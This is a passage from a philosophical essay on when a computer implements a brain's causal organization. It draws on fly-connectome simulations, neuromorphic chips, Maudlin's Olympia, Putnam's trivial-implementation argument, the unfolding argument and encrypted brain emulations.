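Nobody could check every transition of such a machine, as we did for the small one. We can be confident about the unvisited states because the processor applies the same update instructions to whatever numbers are in memory. If the instructions are right for all values of v, g and the incoming spikes, they are right for combinations that no run will ever reach.

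### What the fly experiments test

Shiu and colleagues routinely intervened on the guest. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn by removing its output, and measured the effect on MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. They also stimulated 106 types of cell in the model and used light to activate the same types in living flies. At 50 spikes per second, the model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types predicted not to cause extension also did.

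Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their predictions, and 91 per cent of those agreed with the experiments. The figure falls to 84 per cent without the light experiment, in which most cell types did nothing. The connections clearly matter, because stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when they were shuffled at random.

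This is good evidence that the guest resembles a fly's brain in some important respects, but it has no bearing on whether the computer implements the guest, since a computer running the shuffled network would implement that network just as well. The resemblance is also limited, because the model leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions (direct electrical connections) and neuropeptides (signalling molecules). Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. Shiu and colleagues suspect this is why the model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. So the computer implements an automaton with much of the fly's wiring, but probably not one fine-grained enough to determine all of the fly's behaviour.

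One second of the fly's activity took about five minutes to simulate on a single processor thread. Chalmers's conditions for implementation don't include speed, so this slowness doesn't count against implementation. Smythe imagines a stadium's lights showing the states of a mind program at two or three changes a second, and finds it hard to believe that the display would be thinking. If this objection is good, it counts against the claim that implementing the automaton is enough for a mind.

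Nobody is close to having an automaton of a human brain to run. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* rates existing models on ten dimensions, and none scores highly on all of them. When the report was completed in September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, at single-cell resolution. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses was about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 out of roughly 16,000 cells in it. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and mainly test whether the hardware can handle that scale.

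Processing speed is no longer the main obstacle to simulating mammalian brains. According to the report, one powerful graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain made of simple neurons. But the chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the model would need one to two terabytes. Spreading the model over many chips makes communication between them a bottleneck.

### Do brain-like chips avoid sharing?

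Neuromorphic chips have an architecture inspired by the brain, with many small processing units that send each other spikes. Most digital ones still don't give each simulated neuron its own circuit.

Wang and colleagues ran the fly model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They spread about 140,000 neurons over 1,440 cores, nearly a hundred per core, and each core has its own small memory. For its neurons, a core runs a short program that reads the input that has arrived, updates v and g, and sends out a spike if one is due. One simulated second took 54 milliseconds, about 80 times faster than the reference simulation on their conventional computer. This host does far more at once than a one-processor machine and has no memory shared by all the cores, but neurons on the same core still share its circuitry.

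In time-multiplexing, one physical circuit simulates several neurons in turn. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) describes how the single neuron circuit in each core of IBM's TrueNorth chip does this for up to 256 neurons. A survey, *Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (2020), lists the same method for the SpiNNaker system and the original Loihi. *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (2019) explains that sharing circuits saves silicon, whereas analog chips, which use the physics of the circuit itself to reproduce a neuron's behaviour, need a distinct circuit for every neuron or synapse.

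BrainScaleS-2 is a chip of this second kind. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes how its users assign particular circuits to particular neurons. The circuits change continuously, about a thousand times faster than real neurons, though spikes travel between them in digital form. Neurons can still share circuits. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes splitting a network too big for the chip into parts and running them one after another on the same circuits. This is practical mainly for networks in which signals flow one way or whose loops fit on the chip, so it wouldn't suit a brain full of long loops.

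In the two-component example, one processor updates both x and y, and the transitions are still correct. This suggests that a machine can implement a network even when the network's components share a circuit. If sharing a circuit ruled this out, much of the hardware that engineers designed for neural networks would fail to implement them, as would an ordinary computer.

In the Loihi 2 version of the fly, some connections share a stored entry. Some neurons in the model receive connections from thousands of others, as many as 10,356, and storing every connection separately would have taken too much memory. Many connections to the same neuron have the same strength and delay, so Wang and colleagues stored one entry for each such group. No neuron then needed more than 165 entries. Changing one of these entries would change every connection in its group.

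Whether the chip still meets Chalmers's conditions depends on what the guest's components are. If they are the neurons' changing values and the spikes in transit, then connection strengths are part of the rules, and the rules can share storage without violating the conditions. If each synapse is a component with its own changing state, as it would have to be in a brain that learns, then the chip fails the conditions because separate components share the same storage. Wang and colleagues point out that the method works because the strengths in this model never change. The same chip can therefore implement a coarse-grained automaton of the brain without implementing a finer-grained one.

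Strictly speaking, their chip implements a slightly different automaton from the original model. It could store connection strengths only from −256 to 255, so they reduced 1,091 stronger connections to fit that range. They also simplified how the external stimulus reached the sugar neurons. These changes shifted some firing rates. When they made the same two changes in an ordinary software simulation, its average firing rates matched the chip's. This check is sensible but weaker than checking the transitions, because machines with different transitions can have the same averages.

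### Continuous brains and discrete automata

A brain varies continuously and an automaton doesn't, but Chalmers expects the brain's noise to outweigh the small differences between them. Shorter time steps and more digits of precision make those differences smaller. In a chaotic system, though, a tiny rounding error can grow into a large difference in behaviour. Chalmers accepts this, and replies that slightly different noise would also have changed what the brain did. The automaton therefore behaves as the brain might have on that occasion. It seems unreasonable to demand that the automaton match the brain more closely than the brain would match itself if the same moment happened twice.

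The fly model gives some idea of how much step size matters. Wang and colleagues also ran it with steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than before, so the 1.8-millisecond delay and the 2.2-millisecond recovery period both became two steps. Firing rates still broadly followed the reference simulation, and the longer steps reduced one of the discrepancies that the simplified stimulus had caused.

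The reply about noise deals with precision, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks that continuous change is part of the organization a mind needs. Chalmers's answer to this person is to let the components take real-number values and replace the step-by-step rules with differential equations. A digital computer could only approximate an automaton of that kind, and an analog chip with a circuit for each neuron might come closer. But Chalmers adds that noise prevents any physical system from implementing such an automaton exactly, which would include the brain.

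## Would a recording, a lookup table or an unrolled network do as well?

A computer running a brain automaton could produce a brain's behaviour, but in principle so could devices that work nothing like a brain. Chalmers therefore doesn't rest his case on behaviour. He allows that any behaviour might come from a system with no mind, such as one of the giant lookup tables described by the philosopher Ned Block.

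Kanai and Ma compare several such devices, using the two-component automaton whose rules are x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u and whose output is x.

### Four machines with the same output

The *register machine* has one memory cell for each of x, y and u, and repeatedly updates x and y. The one-processor host counts as a register machine if we look at it only at step boundaries.

The *unrolled network* has a separate node for each component at each step (x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁ and so on). Each node gets its value once, from the nodes before it, and keeps it. The network is feedforward, meaning that signals only travel forwards. Ten steps of the small automaton take 22 nodes. One second of the fly model, at 0.1 milliseconds a step, would take 10,000 copies of its 127,400 neurons, or about 1.3 billion nodes.

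The *output table* stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. If the fly's only input were a single on-off signal, there would be 1,024 possible histories of ten inputs, and the number of possible histories for one second would have more than 3,000 digits.

The *recording* replays the output of one run. Suppose the automaton started at (1, 0) with the input u held at 0, so that the output was 1, 0, 1, 0. If the first input had been 1, the automaton's third output would have been 0, but the recording still gives 1.

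The first three machines all respond correctly to different inputs, so we have to interfere with their insides to tell them apart. If we start the register machine at (1, 0) with u at 0 and hold y at 0, the output becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. In the unrolled network, y₀ is already 0, so holding it there changes nothing. To get the same output, we would have to hold every later y node at 0 too. For a one-off change, a single node is enough, because setting y₀ to 1 has the same later effects in the network as setting y to 1 in the register machine.

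| Machine | The recorded run | Other inputs | A one-off change to y | Holding y fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register machine | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches, by holding one cell |
| Unrolled network | Matches | Matches until the nodes run out | Matches, at the node for that step | Matches only if we fix a node for every step |
| Output table | Matches | Matches until the entries run out | Usually nothing to change | Usually nothing to hold |
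| Recording | Matches | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The unrolled network is the hardest of these to classify. Chalmers requires each component to have its own physical region, which rules the network out because each component is in a new place at every step. But the same requirement would rule out computers with virtual memory, which he wants to include. Those computers also move components around, but they keep track of them with pointers. The network has no pointers, but it isn't obvious why this should matter.

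The table includes the word "usually" because an output table can have more structure than one might expect. Suppose that the automaton starts at (0, 0) and the device stores the input history in a row of cells, newest first, with zeros in the unused cells. Let y be 1 if the odd places contain an odd number of 1s, and let x be 1 if the even places do. When an input arrives, the stored inputs all move along one place. Those that counted towards y now count towards x, and those that counted towards x now count towards y, along with the new input. These are the automaton's rules, and separate cells hold x and y, so the device implements the automaton until the row fills up. This works because XOR lets each past input affect just one component at a time. In a brain, a single input may affect many components at once, so a table of the brain's outputs would be very unlikely to divide into separate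 components in this way.

### Equivalence from outside and from inside

Kanai and Ma first define equivalence by outward behaviour. For a state s and a sequence of future inputs w, let b(s, w) be the output after those inputs. Two states s and s* are equivalent if b(s, w) = b(s*, w) for every w. Grouping equivalent states gives the system's "canonical structure". Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure.

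The states of the two-component automaton fall into four groups, because its present output reveals x and its next output reveals y. An endless output table has infinitely many entries, but they fall into the same four groups. The states of the recoded automaton, with components p = x and q = x XOR y, also fall into these groups, although its components interact differently.

Kanai and Ma proposed this definition in earlier work but now consider it incomplete as an account of what matters to consciousness. Their richer definition adds interventions, such as setting y to 0, and readouts, such as the value of y or of x and y together. The role of a state s is a function ρ(s)(a, ω, J) that gives the successive values of the readout J when the system starts in s, undergoes the intervention a and receives the inputs ω. Under this definition, two states are equivalent only if their roles agree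 for every a, ω and J.

To compare a machine M with a brain B, Kanai and Ma require one-to-one matchings between their states, inputs, interventions and readouts. If h stands for all these matchings, and Δ(s, a, ω) is the state that follows s, then

h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a), h(ω))

Intervening on the brain and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the machine. The readouts must match in the same way. M must also include a counterpart of anything in the body or surroundings that belongs to the organization being matched. If M meets these conditions, and the states on both sides are real divisions in the systems' own workings, then M *realizes* B.

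Kanai and Ma's theorem that M and B share conscious properties then follows in one step, because M and B have the same organization and the theorem assumes that conscious properties depend only on organization. They admit that the substantive claims are in that assumption and in the definition of realization.

The weak point in that definition is the list of interventions. A one-to-one matching can't include everything someone could do to a computer, because changing the scratch cell t in mid-step has no counterpart in the guest. It also can't include everything someone could do to a brain if the automaton's smallest parts are neurons. Kanai and Ma say that a system's own organization should determine the list, but a computer's stored program is as much part of its organization as the values of x and y. Whether the unrolled network passes also depends on the list. If the list contained only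 one-off changes and readings at particular steps, the network would pass until it ran out of nodes.

### The unfolding argument

Unrolled networks are also the basis of a well-known objection to theories on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call these causal structure theories. One is recurrent processing theory, which requires signals to loop back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Another is integrated information theory (IIT), which measures consciousness by a number, φ, that is zero for every feedforward system. The argument has four premises:

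1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that it ties to people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any system with loops, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output behaviour, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output behaviour, except by measuring brain activity or other inner workings.
4. We can't assume at the outset that any inner measurement indicates consciousness, because the brain's relation to consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

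If a causal structure theorist concedes that the feedforward system is conscious, the theory is false. If the theorist insists that it is unconscious, no experiment could support this claim, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant, which turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. The patient still reports hearing rain. Stimulating the brain with electrodes wouldn't distinguish the implant from the original tissue, because the stimulation is another input, and a feedforward system could match the responses to that too. Doerig and colleagues accept that such a system would usually need many more neurons. They think brains have loops because loops save space and energy, and that this could explain why estimates of φ are higher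 in people who are awake.

Kanai and Ma reply that the argument establishes only outward equivalence. This is true, but Doerig and colleagues already accept that the two systems differ internally. They object that no evidence could show that the difference matters to consciousness. The richer equivalence describes the difference precisely but provides no such evidence, and Kanai and Ma deliberately leave open whether a persistent component like y matters.

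The argument is a weaker objection to the principle of organizational invariance, because the principle doesn't imply that an unrolled brain with a different organization is unconscious.

People who want to deny that an unrolled brain is conscious have argued for considering more kinds of evidence. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, objects that the unfolding argument gives no weight to first-person experience, which healthy adults can use to check their own reports. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that if experience can vary while everything measurable stays the same, we can't trust reports of first-person experience, and IIT's axioms rest on such reports. Albantakis's more promising reply is that we should judge theories by how much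 of human experience they explain. If a theory explained in detail why space, colour and the passing of time feel as they do, we would have some reason to believe what it implies about unfamiliar systems. That reason would not be conclusive, because a rival theory might explain the same facts without requiring loops.

Doerig and colleagues prefer theories about what a system does, such as global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. They sketch a feedforward network that broadcasts in this way. But an output table with the same behaviour has no specialized processes to broadcast to. Either the table still counts as having a workspace, and behaviour is all that matters, or global workspace theory also depends on inner workings, and the unfolding argument is a problem for it too.

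### Maudlin's lazy machine

A recording does not implement the automaton because an implementation must be able to respond differently to different inputs, and a recording would do the same thing whatever the input. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, uses this requirement against computational theories of the mind by asking how little a machine has to do to run a program.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape gives Klara a toothache. Maudlin works out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and lines them up in that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, he uses duplicates connected by pipes. A simple arm then moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs just as Klara would have. The arm is only a recording, because its motion doesn't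 depend on what the troughs contain.

Maudlin then adds a float to each trough. A chain connects each float to a copy of Klara that is ready to continue from that stage but has a block of wood jamming its gears. If a trough isn't as expected, its float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. On the expected tape, no float moves, so no copy starts. But Olympia would now respond correctly to any tape, so it is running the program.

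According to Maudlin, this shows that three claims can't all be true:

- Running the right program is enough for the toothache.
- A system that performs only a trivial computation can't have the toothache.
- What a system feels at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The arm alone and Olympia go through the same physical activity. But Olympia has a toothache because it runs the program, while the arm has none because it performs only a trivial computation.

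Maudlin thinks that a computationalist can't give up either of the first two claims, and that giving up the third has absurd results. If someone hung a strip of metal among the gears of each copy, without the strip touching anything, the copies could no longer start. The toothache would then vanish, although nothing that happens in the machine would have changed. If the chains slowly rusted instead, the toothache would end when they became too weak to pull out the blocks.

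The same trick works on the two-component automaton. Suppose a recording of one run writes the values into the x and y cells, and a sensor switches control to an ordinary processor whenever x, y or u differs from the recording. This machine makes all eight transitions correctly and has separate cells for x and y, so it meets Chalmers's conditions even though the processor does nothing during the recorded run.

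Not everyone accepts the third claim. On IIT, as Albantakis explains, silent neurons can contribute to experience if they have working connections, a prediction researchers are testing. The theory also implies that changing the connections can change the experience without changing any activity. Defenders of IIT can therefore accept that idle parts matter, but most computationalists would rather find something wrong with Olympia.

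### Does the idle machinery count?

Barnes (1991) argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that Olympia doesn't compute, because in a genuine computation the input is an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia's arm would move the same way even if someone disconnected the floats and changed the water levels.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, changes the definition of implementation instead. On Klein's account, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing, and a system can implement a program for some inputs without handling them all. This makes the extra machinery unnecessary, so jamming it makes no difference. A later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, accepts that Olympia computes but classes it with Turing's O-machines, which get some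 of their answers from an unexplained "oracle". Olympia would then not undermine arguments about ordinary Turing machines.

Kanai and Ma require the components that carry the unused transitions to be active in the actual run. In the register machine, the y cell passes this test because the machine reads and rewrites it at every step. Kanai and Ma say that Olympia fails because its armature is idle, but the armature is the part that moves, so they presumably mean the jammed copies. They also say that the requirement follows from their conditions for real divisions in a system, one of which is that interventions have lawful effects. It isn't clear that it follows, since draining a trough that should be full would lawfully start one of the copies.

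An ordinary emulator also contains idle parts. Suppose we replace the instruction y := t XOR u with two branches: if u is 0, y := t, and if u is 1, y := 1 − t. While u stays at 0, the processor never reaches the second branch. Erasing that branch would change nothing that happens, just as the strip of metal changes nothing in Olympia. Yet the emulator would stop implementing the guest, by Chalmers's definition, once the branch was erased.

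The requirement is too strict if it means that every part any transition might need has to be active. This emulator would then fail even before the erasure, and so would a brain, because many of its synapses do nothing in a given second. Maudlin himself thinks it absurd that cutting an unused synapse could end someone's experience.

Kanai and Ma's example of the y cell suggests that the requirement applies only to the components that hold the guest's state. A better requirement than activity is that these components' present values must actually produce their next values. The branching emulator meets this requirement because the present contents of x and y produce the next ones. In the machine with the recording and the sensor, the x and y cells also change at each step, but the recording produces their next values. The revised requirement is close to Barnes's condition, and to Maudlin's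 own suggestion that physical activity should directly support the relations that make up a program.

An ordinary emulator meets this requirement, but recordings and Olympia do not. The difference is clear for x and y and slightly less clear for the input, u. The emulator stays on the first branch when its test shows that u isn't 1, much as Olympia's arm keeps going because no float has moved.

On Klein's account, the emulator with the erased branch still implements the guest for runs in which u is 0, and has only lost the ability to handle other inputs. This seems right for a passing experience, which shouldn't depend on a branch that the processor never reaches. But the emulator no longer has all of the guest's organization, because it would go wrong as soon as u became 1. Chalmers's requirement that every transition be correct may therefore be the right test of whether a machine has a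 brain's organization, but too strict a test of whether it has a single experience, such as a toothache.

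## Does implementation carry through layers of virtual machines?

In the earlier example, one processor ran the guest directly. A brain emulation on a real computer would rest on several layers of software. At the bottom, circuits whose voltages change with each tick of a clock run machine code, the processor's own instructions. Suppose the machine code is an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in a more convenient language. A neuron-updating program written in that language runs the brain automaton. Each layer implements the one above it, but the computer has the brain's causal organization only if the circuits at the bottom implement the automaton at the top.

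According to what Mallah calls the simulation principle, if a computer implements one computation, and that computation implements a second, the computer also implements the second. To determine whether one abstract computation implements another, we treat the first one's states as physical states and its rules as laws of physics. Chalmers also accepts that a computer can implement a program indirectly, by implementing another program that implements it.

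### Composing the mappings

For two neighbouring layers above the circuits, let f map circuit states to states of the lower computation, and let g map those to states of the upper one. If the circuits are in state s, the upper computation is in state g(f(s)).

Suppose the upper computation's rules take it from S to S′. The lower computation implements the upper one, so any lower state that counts as S leads, in one or more steps, to one that counts as S′. The circuits implement the lower computation, so they go through physical counterparts of those steps and get from any state that counts as S to one that counts as S′. This also holds for states the computer never enters, because f has to be right for every transition of the lower computation. The same argument applies to a third or fourth layer.

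The step boundaries become rarer with each layer. If an instruction takes four ticks, the interpreter executes 50 instructions for each line of the program, and the program runs five lines per guest step, a guest step takes 4 × 50 × 5 = 1,000 ticks. So the composed mapping assigns a guest state to the circuits at only one tick in a thousand.

In *The Varieties of Computation*, Chalmers endorses abstract state machines as a formal account of how one level implements another. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich devised these machines to describe algorithms at any level of detail. A state is a collection of named values, and a program is a set of updates that take effect simultaneously. The two lines x := y and y := x XOR u, which failed on the one-processor host, are therefore a correct program for the guest. A more detailed abstract state machine can include the scratch cell and the program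 counter, and we can then prove that one pass through its five instructions amounts to one step of the simpler machine.

All of this assumes that f and g are acceptable mappings. So far they only have to get the transitions right, and without further limits almost anything would implement almost any automaton.

### Mappings that do all the work

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs. Chalmers explains the argument using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Outside radiation keeps the rock from being in the same total state twice. We can therefore group its states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A and the rest as B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA.

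Chalmers objects that the rock's transitions aren't reliable, since slightly different surroundings would have produced different ones, and that the mapping ignores formal states that never came up. He also shows that a system with a clock and a dial overcomes both objections. The clock goes reliably through states that never repeat, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, which alternate with each other. We count the successive clock states as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. If someone had set the dial to 2 instead of 1, the system would have gone through C and D as the rules require, so the transitions between unvisited states are right too.

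A clock doesn't respond to inputs, so it can't implement an automaton that does. But Chalmers finds that adding an input memory, which records every input so far, is enough to make an arbitrary mapping work again. The mapping can assign to each record whatever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, so only the outputs still have to be right. Suppose an automaton tests whether its input is a prime number but outputs 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 would implement that automaton if it had an input memory and a dial.

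In these cases the automaton's states have no parts. When the states do have parts, as in a CSA, the trick nearly always fails, because recombining the parts leads to wrong transitions. It can still work if every part keeps a complete record of all the parts, but with three parts the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. Chalmers therefore treats such systems as a problem only in principle. He thinks they lack the right causal structure, but leaves it to others to say exactly what they lack.

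Mallah thinks the problem is more serious, because an ordinary weighing scale can do the same thing for a single step. Suppose a scale has separate places for weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams. Its pointer moves to a position from 0 to 7 that shows which weights are present. If we call positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 "prime" and the others "not prime", the scale gives the right answer for every three-digit binary number. We can also decide, digit by digit, whether a missing weight stands for 0 or 1. In Mallah's version, this lets an empty scale "compute" that 17 is prime. The person who chose the labels worked out which numbers are prime, while the scale only added up weights.

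### Limits on the mapping

An obvious remedy is to allow only natural groupings of physical states. If it is an objective matter which systems have minds, the line between natural and unnatural states must also be objective, and Chalmers doubts that it is. He suggests two narrower limits without working them out: a uniform causal mechanism should lie behind each formal transition, and the states in the mapping should be causally relevant to what the system does.

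Chalmers's requirement of separate regions has a clearer purpose, to exclude things like the four-position dial, but the scale meets it. The requirement is also awkward to apply to the middle of a stack of virtual machines, because an interpreter's variables have a location only through the hardware underneath.

Mallah replaces separate regions with two rules about information. Take the physical variables that determine a component's present value:

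1. They must not reveal the earlier values that produced the present one, except so far as the formal value itself reveals them.
2. They must not reveal the present values of the other components.

The scale breaks the first rule because the pointer's position reveals which weights are on the scale, while the label "prime" does not. The two-component host satisfies both rules. Its x cell reveals the old y, which is allowed because the formal value of x reveals it too. Its y cell contains only a 0 or a 1, so it doesn't reveal which combination of x and u produced it.

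A real memory cell might fail if we measured it precisely enough, since its exact voltage could carry a little information about other values. Mallah fixes this by sorting the voltages into ranges that don't overlap and counting only the information about which range the voltage is in. The scale still fails, because "prime" covers several separate ranges, and knowing which of them the pointer is in reveals too much.

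Kanai and Ma set five conditions for a grouping of physical states to be intrinsic to a system:

1. Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to the next.
2. Interventions change the groups and the readouts in a systematic, lawful way.
3. Renaming the system's variables leaves the resulting structure the same.
4. Causal role determines which states belong together, not what an observer takes them to mean.
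5. The present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

The scale seems to meet all of these conditions except the fourth. Adding a weight moves the pointer lawfully, but nothing in the scale responds to positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 in the same way. If an engineer fitted a bell that rang at exactly those positions, the grouping would have a causal role, and the scale would be a crude but real prime tester. This seems the right result, because the list of primes would then be part of the machine. The fourth condition is the vaguest of the five, so the verdict on the scale depends heavily on how one reads it.

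### Relocated, packed and compressed neurons

Any limit strict enough to exclude rocks and scales may also exclude ordinary software. Programs that update large arrays, for instance, often save time by swapping pointers instead of copying values. A host for the two-component automaton could do the same with two cells, L and R, and a pointer p. When p is 0, L holds x and R holds y. When p is 1, L holds y and R holds x. At each step, the program replaces the value in x's cell with x XOR u and then flips p. The cell it changed now counts as y, and the other cell, which still holds the old y, now counts as x. All eight transitions are correct, though no value has moved from one cell to the other.

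Here x has no region of its own, as in a computer with virtual memory. On Chalmers's two-stage proposal, this host implements a larger CSA with the components L, R and p, each in its own region. A purely mathematical relation then connects the larger CSA to the guest. This is the simulation principle with the physical limits applied only to the bottom layer. The mathematical relation also needs limits, or the dial could reappear at the second stage. A good reason to accept p is that the machine itself uses p to find x, so an observer who follows the pointer adds nothing.

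A different problem arises when programs pack several small numbers into one word of memory, the block that a processor reads at once, as they often do. Each bit still has its own place, so the regions stay separate. But suppose two neurons' eight-bit values share a 16-bit word, and the program adds to both with one instruction. If the lower value overflows, a 1 carries into the upper one, and one neuron's value changes another's in a way that the guest's rules forbid. Even if no run ever reaches a state where this happens, the host fails to implement the guest. A spare bit between the values prevents the carry from reaching the upper one.

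Many flash memory cells store two bits as one of four levels of charge. If x and y share such a cell, they share a region, and the cell works like a four-position dial. But when the computer reads the cell, its circuits convert the charge level into two separate bits before the processor uses them. The definition requires only that some suitable mapping exists, so we can place the step boundaries at moments when the bits are physically separate.

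A program might also compress the guest's state. Most neurons are silent at any moment, so it could record 500 silent neurons in a row as the single number 500. None of those neurons has its own memory cell. To make one of them fire from outside, we might have to replace 500 with 200, a spike and 299. If the program unpacks the whole list before each update, we can place the step boundary just after the unpacking, when every neuron has its own cell. If it unpacks a thousand neurons at a time, the neurons never all have their own cells at once. Mallah allows different parts of a computation to complete their transitions at different times, so we could read each neuron while its block is unpacked. Chalmers's definition concerns the whole list of components at once, so we would need the two-stage version here.

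A program that computes directly on the compressed list might not implement the guest. The automaton with components p = x and q = x XOR y was a recoding of this kind. It kept all the information but had a different causal topology.

### Layers that pass separately and fail together

The new limits create a problem for the simulation principle, because a composed mapping can break a limit that each layer satisfies. Mallah's example is a grid of bits in which exactly one bit is 1. The row and column of that bit both depend on the same bits, so they break the second rule about information. Mallah nevertheless wants to count them as separate components, because swapping two columns never changes the row. He therefore relaxes the rule when each component depends on a different dimension of the underlying system.

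Suppose four lamps stand in a row, with exactly one lit. In the first layer, we relabel the lamps as the corners of a two-by-two grid. Each formal lamp corresponds to one physical lamp, so this layer meets the limits. In the second layer, we let x be the lit lamp's row in the grid and y its column, which also meets the limits. But the four lamps are equivalent to the four-position dial, and the two layers together give them an x and a y. Mallah concludes that the principle holds under these limits only if the labels in each layer derive from the labels in the layer below.

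That restriction may be too strong, as Mallah recognizes. It would mean that a Turing machine with a single tape could never implement anything laid out in two dimensions, yet computers with one long row of memory addresses routinely display pictures. The program typically finds the right cell by computing start + column + width × row. Mallah suggests that when the lower layer's rules use rows and columns in this way, the structure can "transfer" to the labels. The same applies to cells that interact only with their neighbours on a grid, even if the transistors are arranged in no particular order. This would also be a natural way to admit the pointer p.

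With transference, the simulation principle no longer follows from the definition. After checking that the principle doesn't make trivial systems count as performing complex computations, Mallah would instead adopt it as a prescription and accept a composed mapping because each of its layers is acceptable. So we can't use the principle as independent evidence that the circuits implement the guest.

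An ordinary brain emulation shouldn't need this help. If each neuron has its own variables in the interpreter, and each variable has its own memory cells, then each neuron has its own memory cells. Separateness is lost only when some layer divides things up in a new way, as the relabeled lamps do. Mallah notes that the mappings usually thought relevant to human cognition, from physical variables to neural networks, don't do this.

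Kanai and Ma's fifth condition also carries through. Let F be a step of the circuits, D the matching step of the lower computation and E the matching step of the upper one, under the same input and intervention. The condition requires that D(f(s)) = f(F(s)) for every circuit state s, and that E(g(m)) = g(D(m)) for every lower state m. Putting f(s) in place of m gives

E(g(f(s))) = g(D(f(s))) = g(f(F(s)))

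so the composed grouping also determines its own next state. No such proof is available for the fourth condition, because it isn't precise enough. Kanai and Ma don't object to virtual machines as such. They describe their own register machine as one, and require that its registers be stable and that physical processes carry out the reading and writing.

### An encrypted brain

Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone with the key can decrypt the result, but to anyone else the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. In the 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a thought experiment by a former student, Andy Drucker, in which someone encrypts a simulation of your brain in this way and hides the only copy of the key in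 another galaxy. The question is whether the computation would silently produce your consciousness.

Whether the computer even implements the brain automaton is easier to examine with a simple scheme from Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*. It isn't secure, but the arithmetic is short. The key is a prime number. To encrypt a bit, we add some multiple of the key to it, and to decrypt, we divide by the key and take the remainder. The remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers that went into it, so the computer can do logic on the encrypted numbers. For XOR it computes a + b − 2ab. The encrypted two-component automaton then has the rules

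x′ = y

y′ = x + u − 2xu

Here is one step, starting with the numbers 16, 6 and 6 in memory.

| | x | y | u | x′ | y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in memory | 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −170 |
| Decrypted with key 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decrypted with key 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With key 3, the guest goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) on input 0, as its rules require. The host implements the guest by Chalmers's definition, because the numbers for x and y have separate places in memory and the arithmetic gives the right remainders in every state, visited or not. The mapping, "divide by 3 and take the remainder", exists whether or not anybody knows the key. We can even intervene on the guest without the key, which we need only to read the result. Writing 1 into y's cell sets y to 1, and replacing the number c there with 1 − c flips y, though we wouldn't know which way.

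Mallah's first rule would exclude this host. If x and u are both 1 and the computer stores each as 16, the new number for y is −480. If both are 0 and it stores each as 15, the new number is −420. The guest's y is 0 either way, but one can tell from the number in memory which values produced it. Sorting the numbers into ranges doesn't help, because numbers that stand for 0 and for 1 are mixed all along the number line. With a secure scheme, nobody could feasibly extract such information without the key, but Mallah's rule doesn't limit the computing power used to extract it.

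The rule seems wrong in this case. It was meant to stop the mapping from doing the automaton's computation, as the labels on the scale did. Here the processor computes the XOR, and the mapping is a single division that is the same for every cell at every step.

### One run, two guests

The bottom row of the table is also a correct step. The same numbers, decrypted with key 5, show the guest going from (1, 1) to (1, 0) on input 1. Wegloop and Vach base their argument on this. They first suppose that a program that behaves like a person has that person's experiences. A single encrypted run could then decrypt with one key to somebody hearing the question "What is your name?" and with another key to somebody watching a cat play with yarn. The run can't be both experiences, so they conclude that the assumption is false and that nobody can simulate consciousness.

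The contradiction disappears if the run contains two guests. The four numbers 15, 10, 6 and 16 encode the four possible pairs of bits, one bit for each key, so the host encodes two automata in the same numbers and runs both. Chalmers expects two minds from a powerful computer that runs two suitable programs at once, and suggests ascribing mental properties to a system together with a particular CSA. This simple scheme also contains an unintended third guest, because the parity of the numbers follows the same rules.

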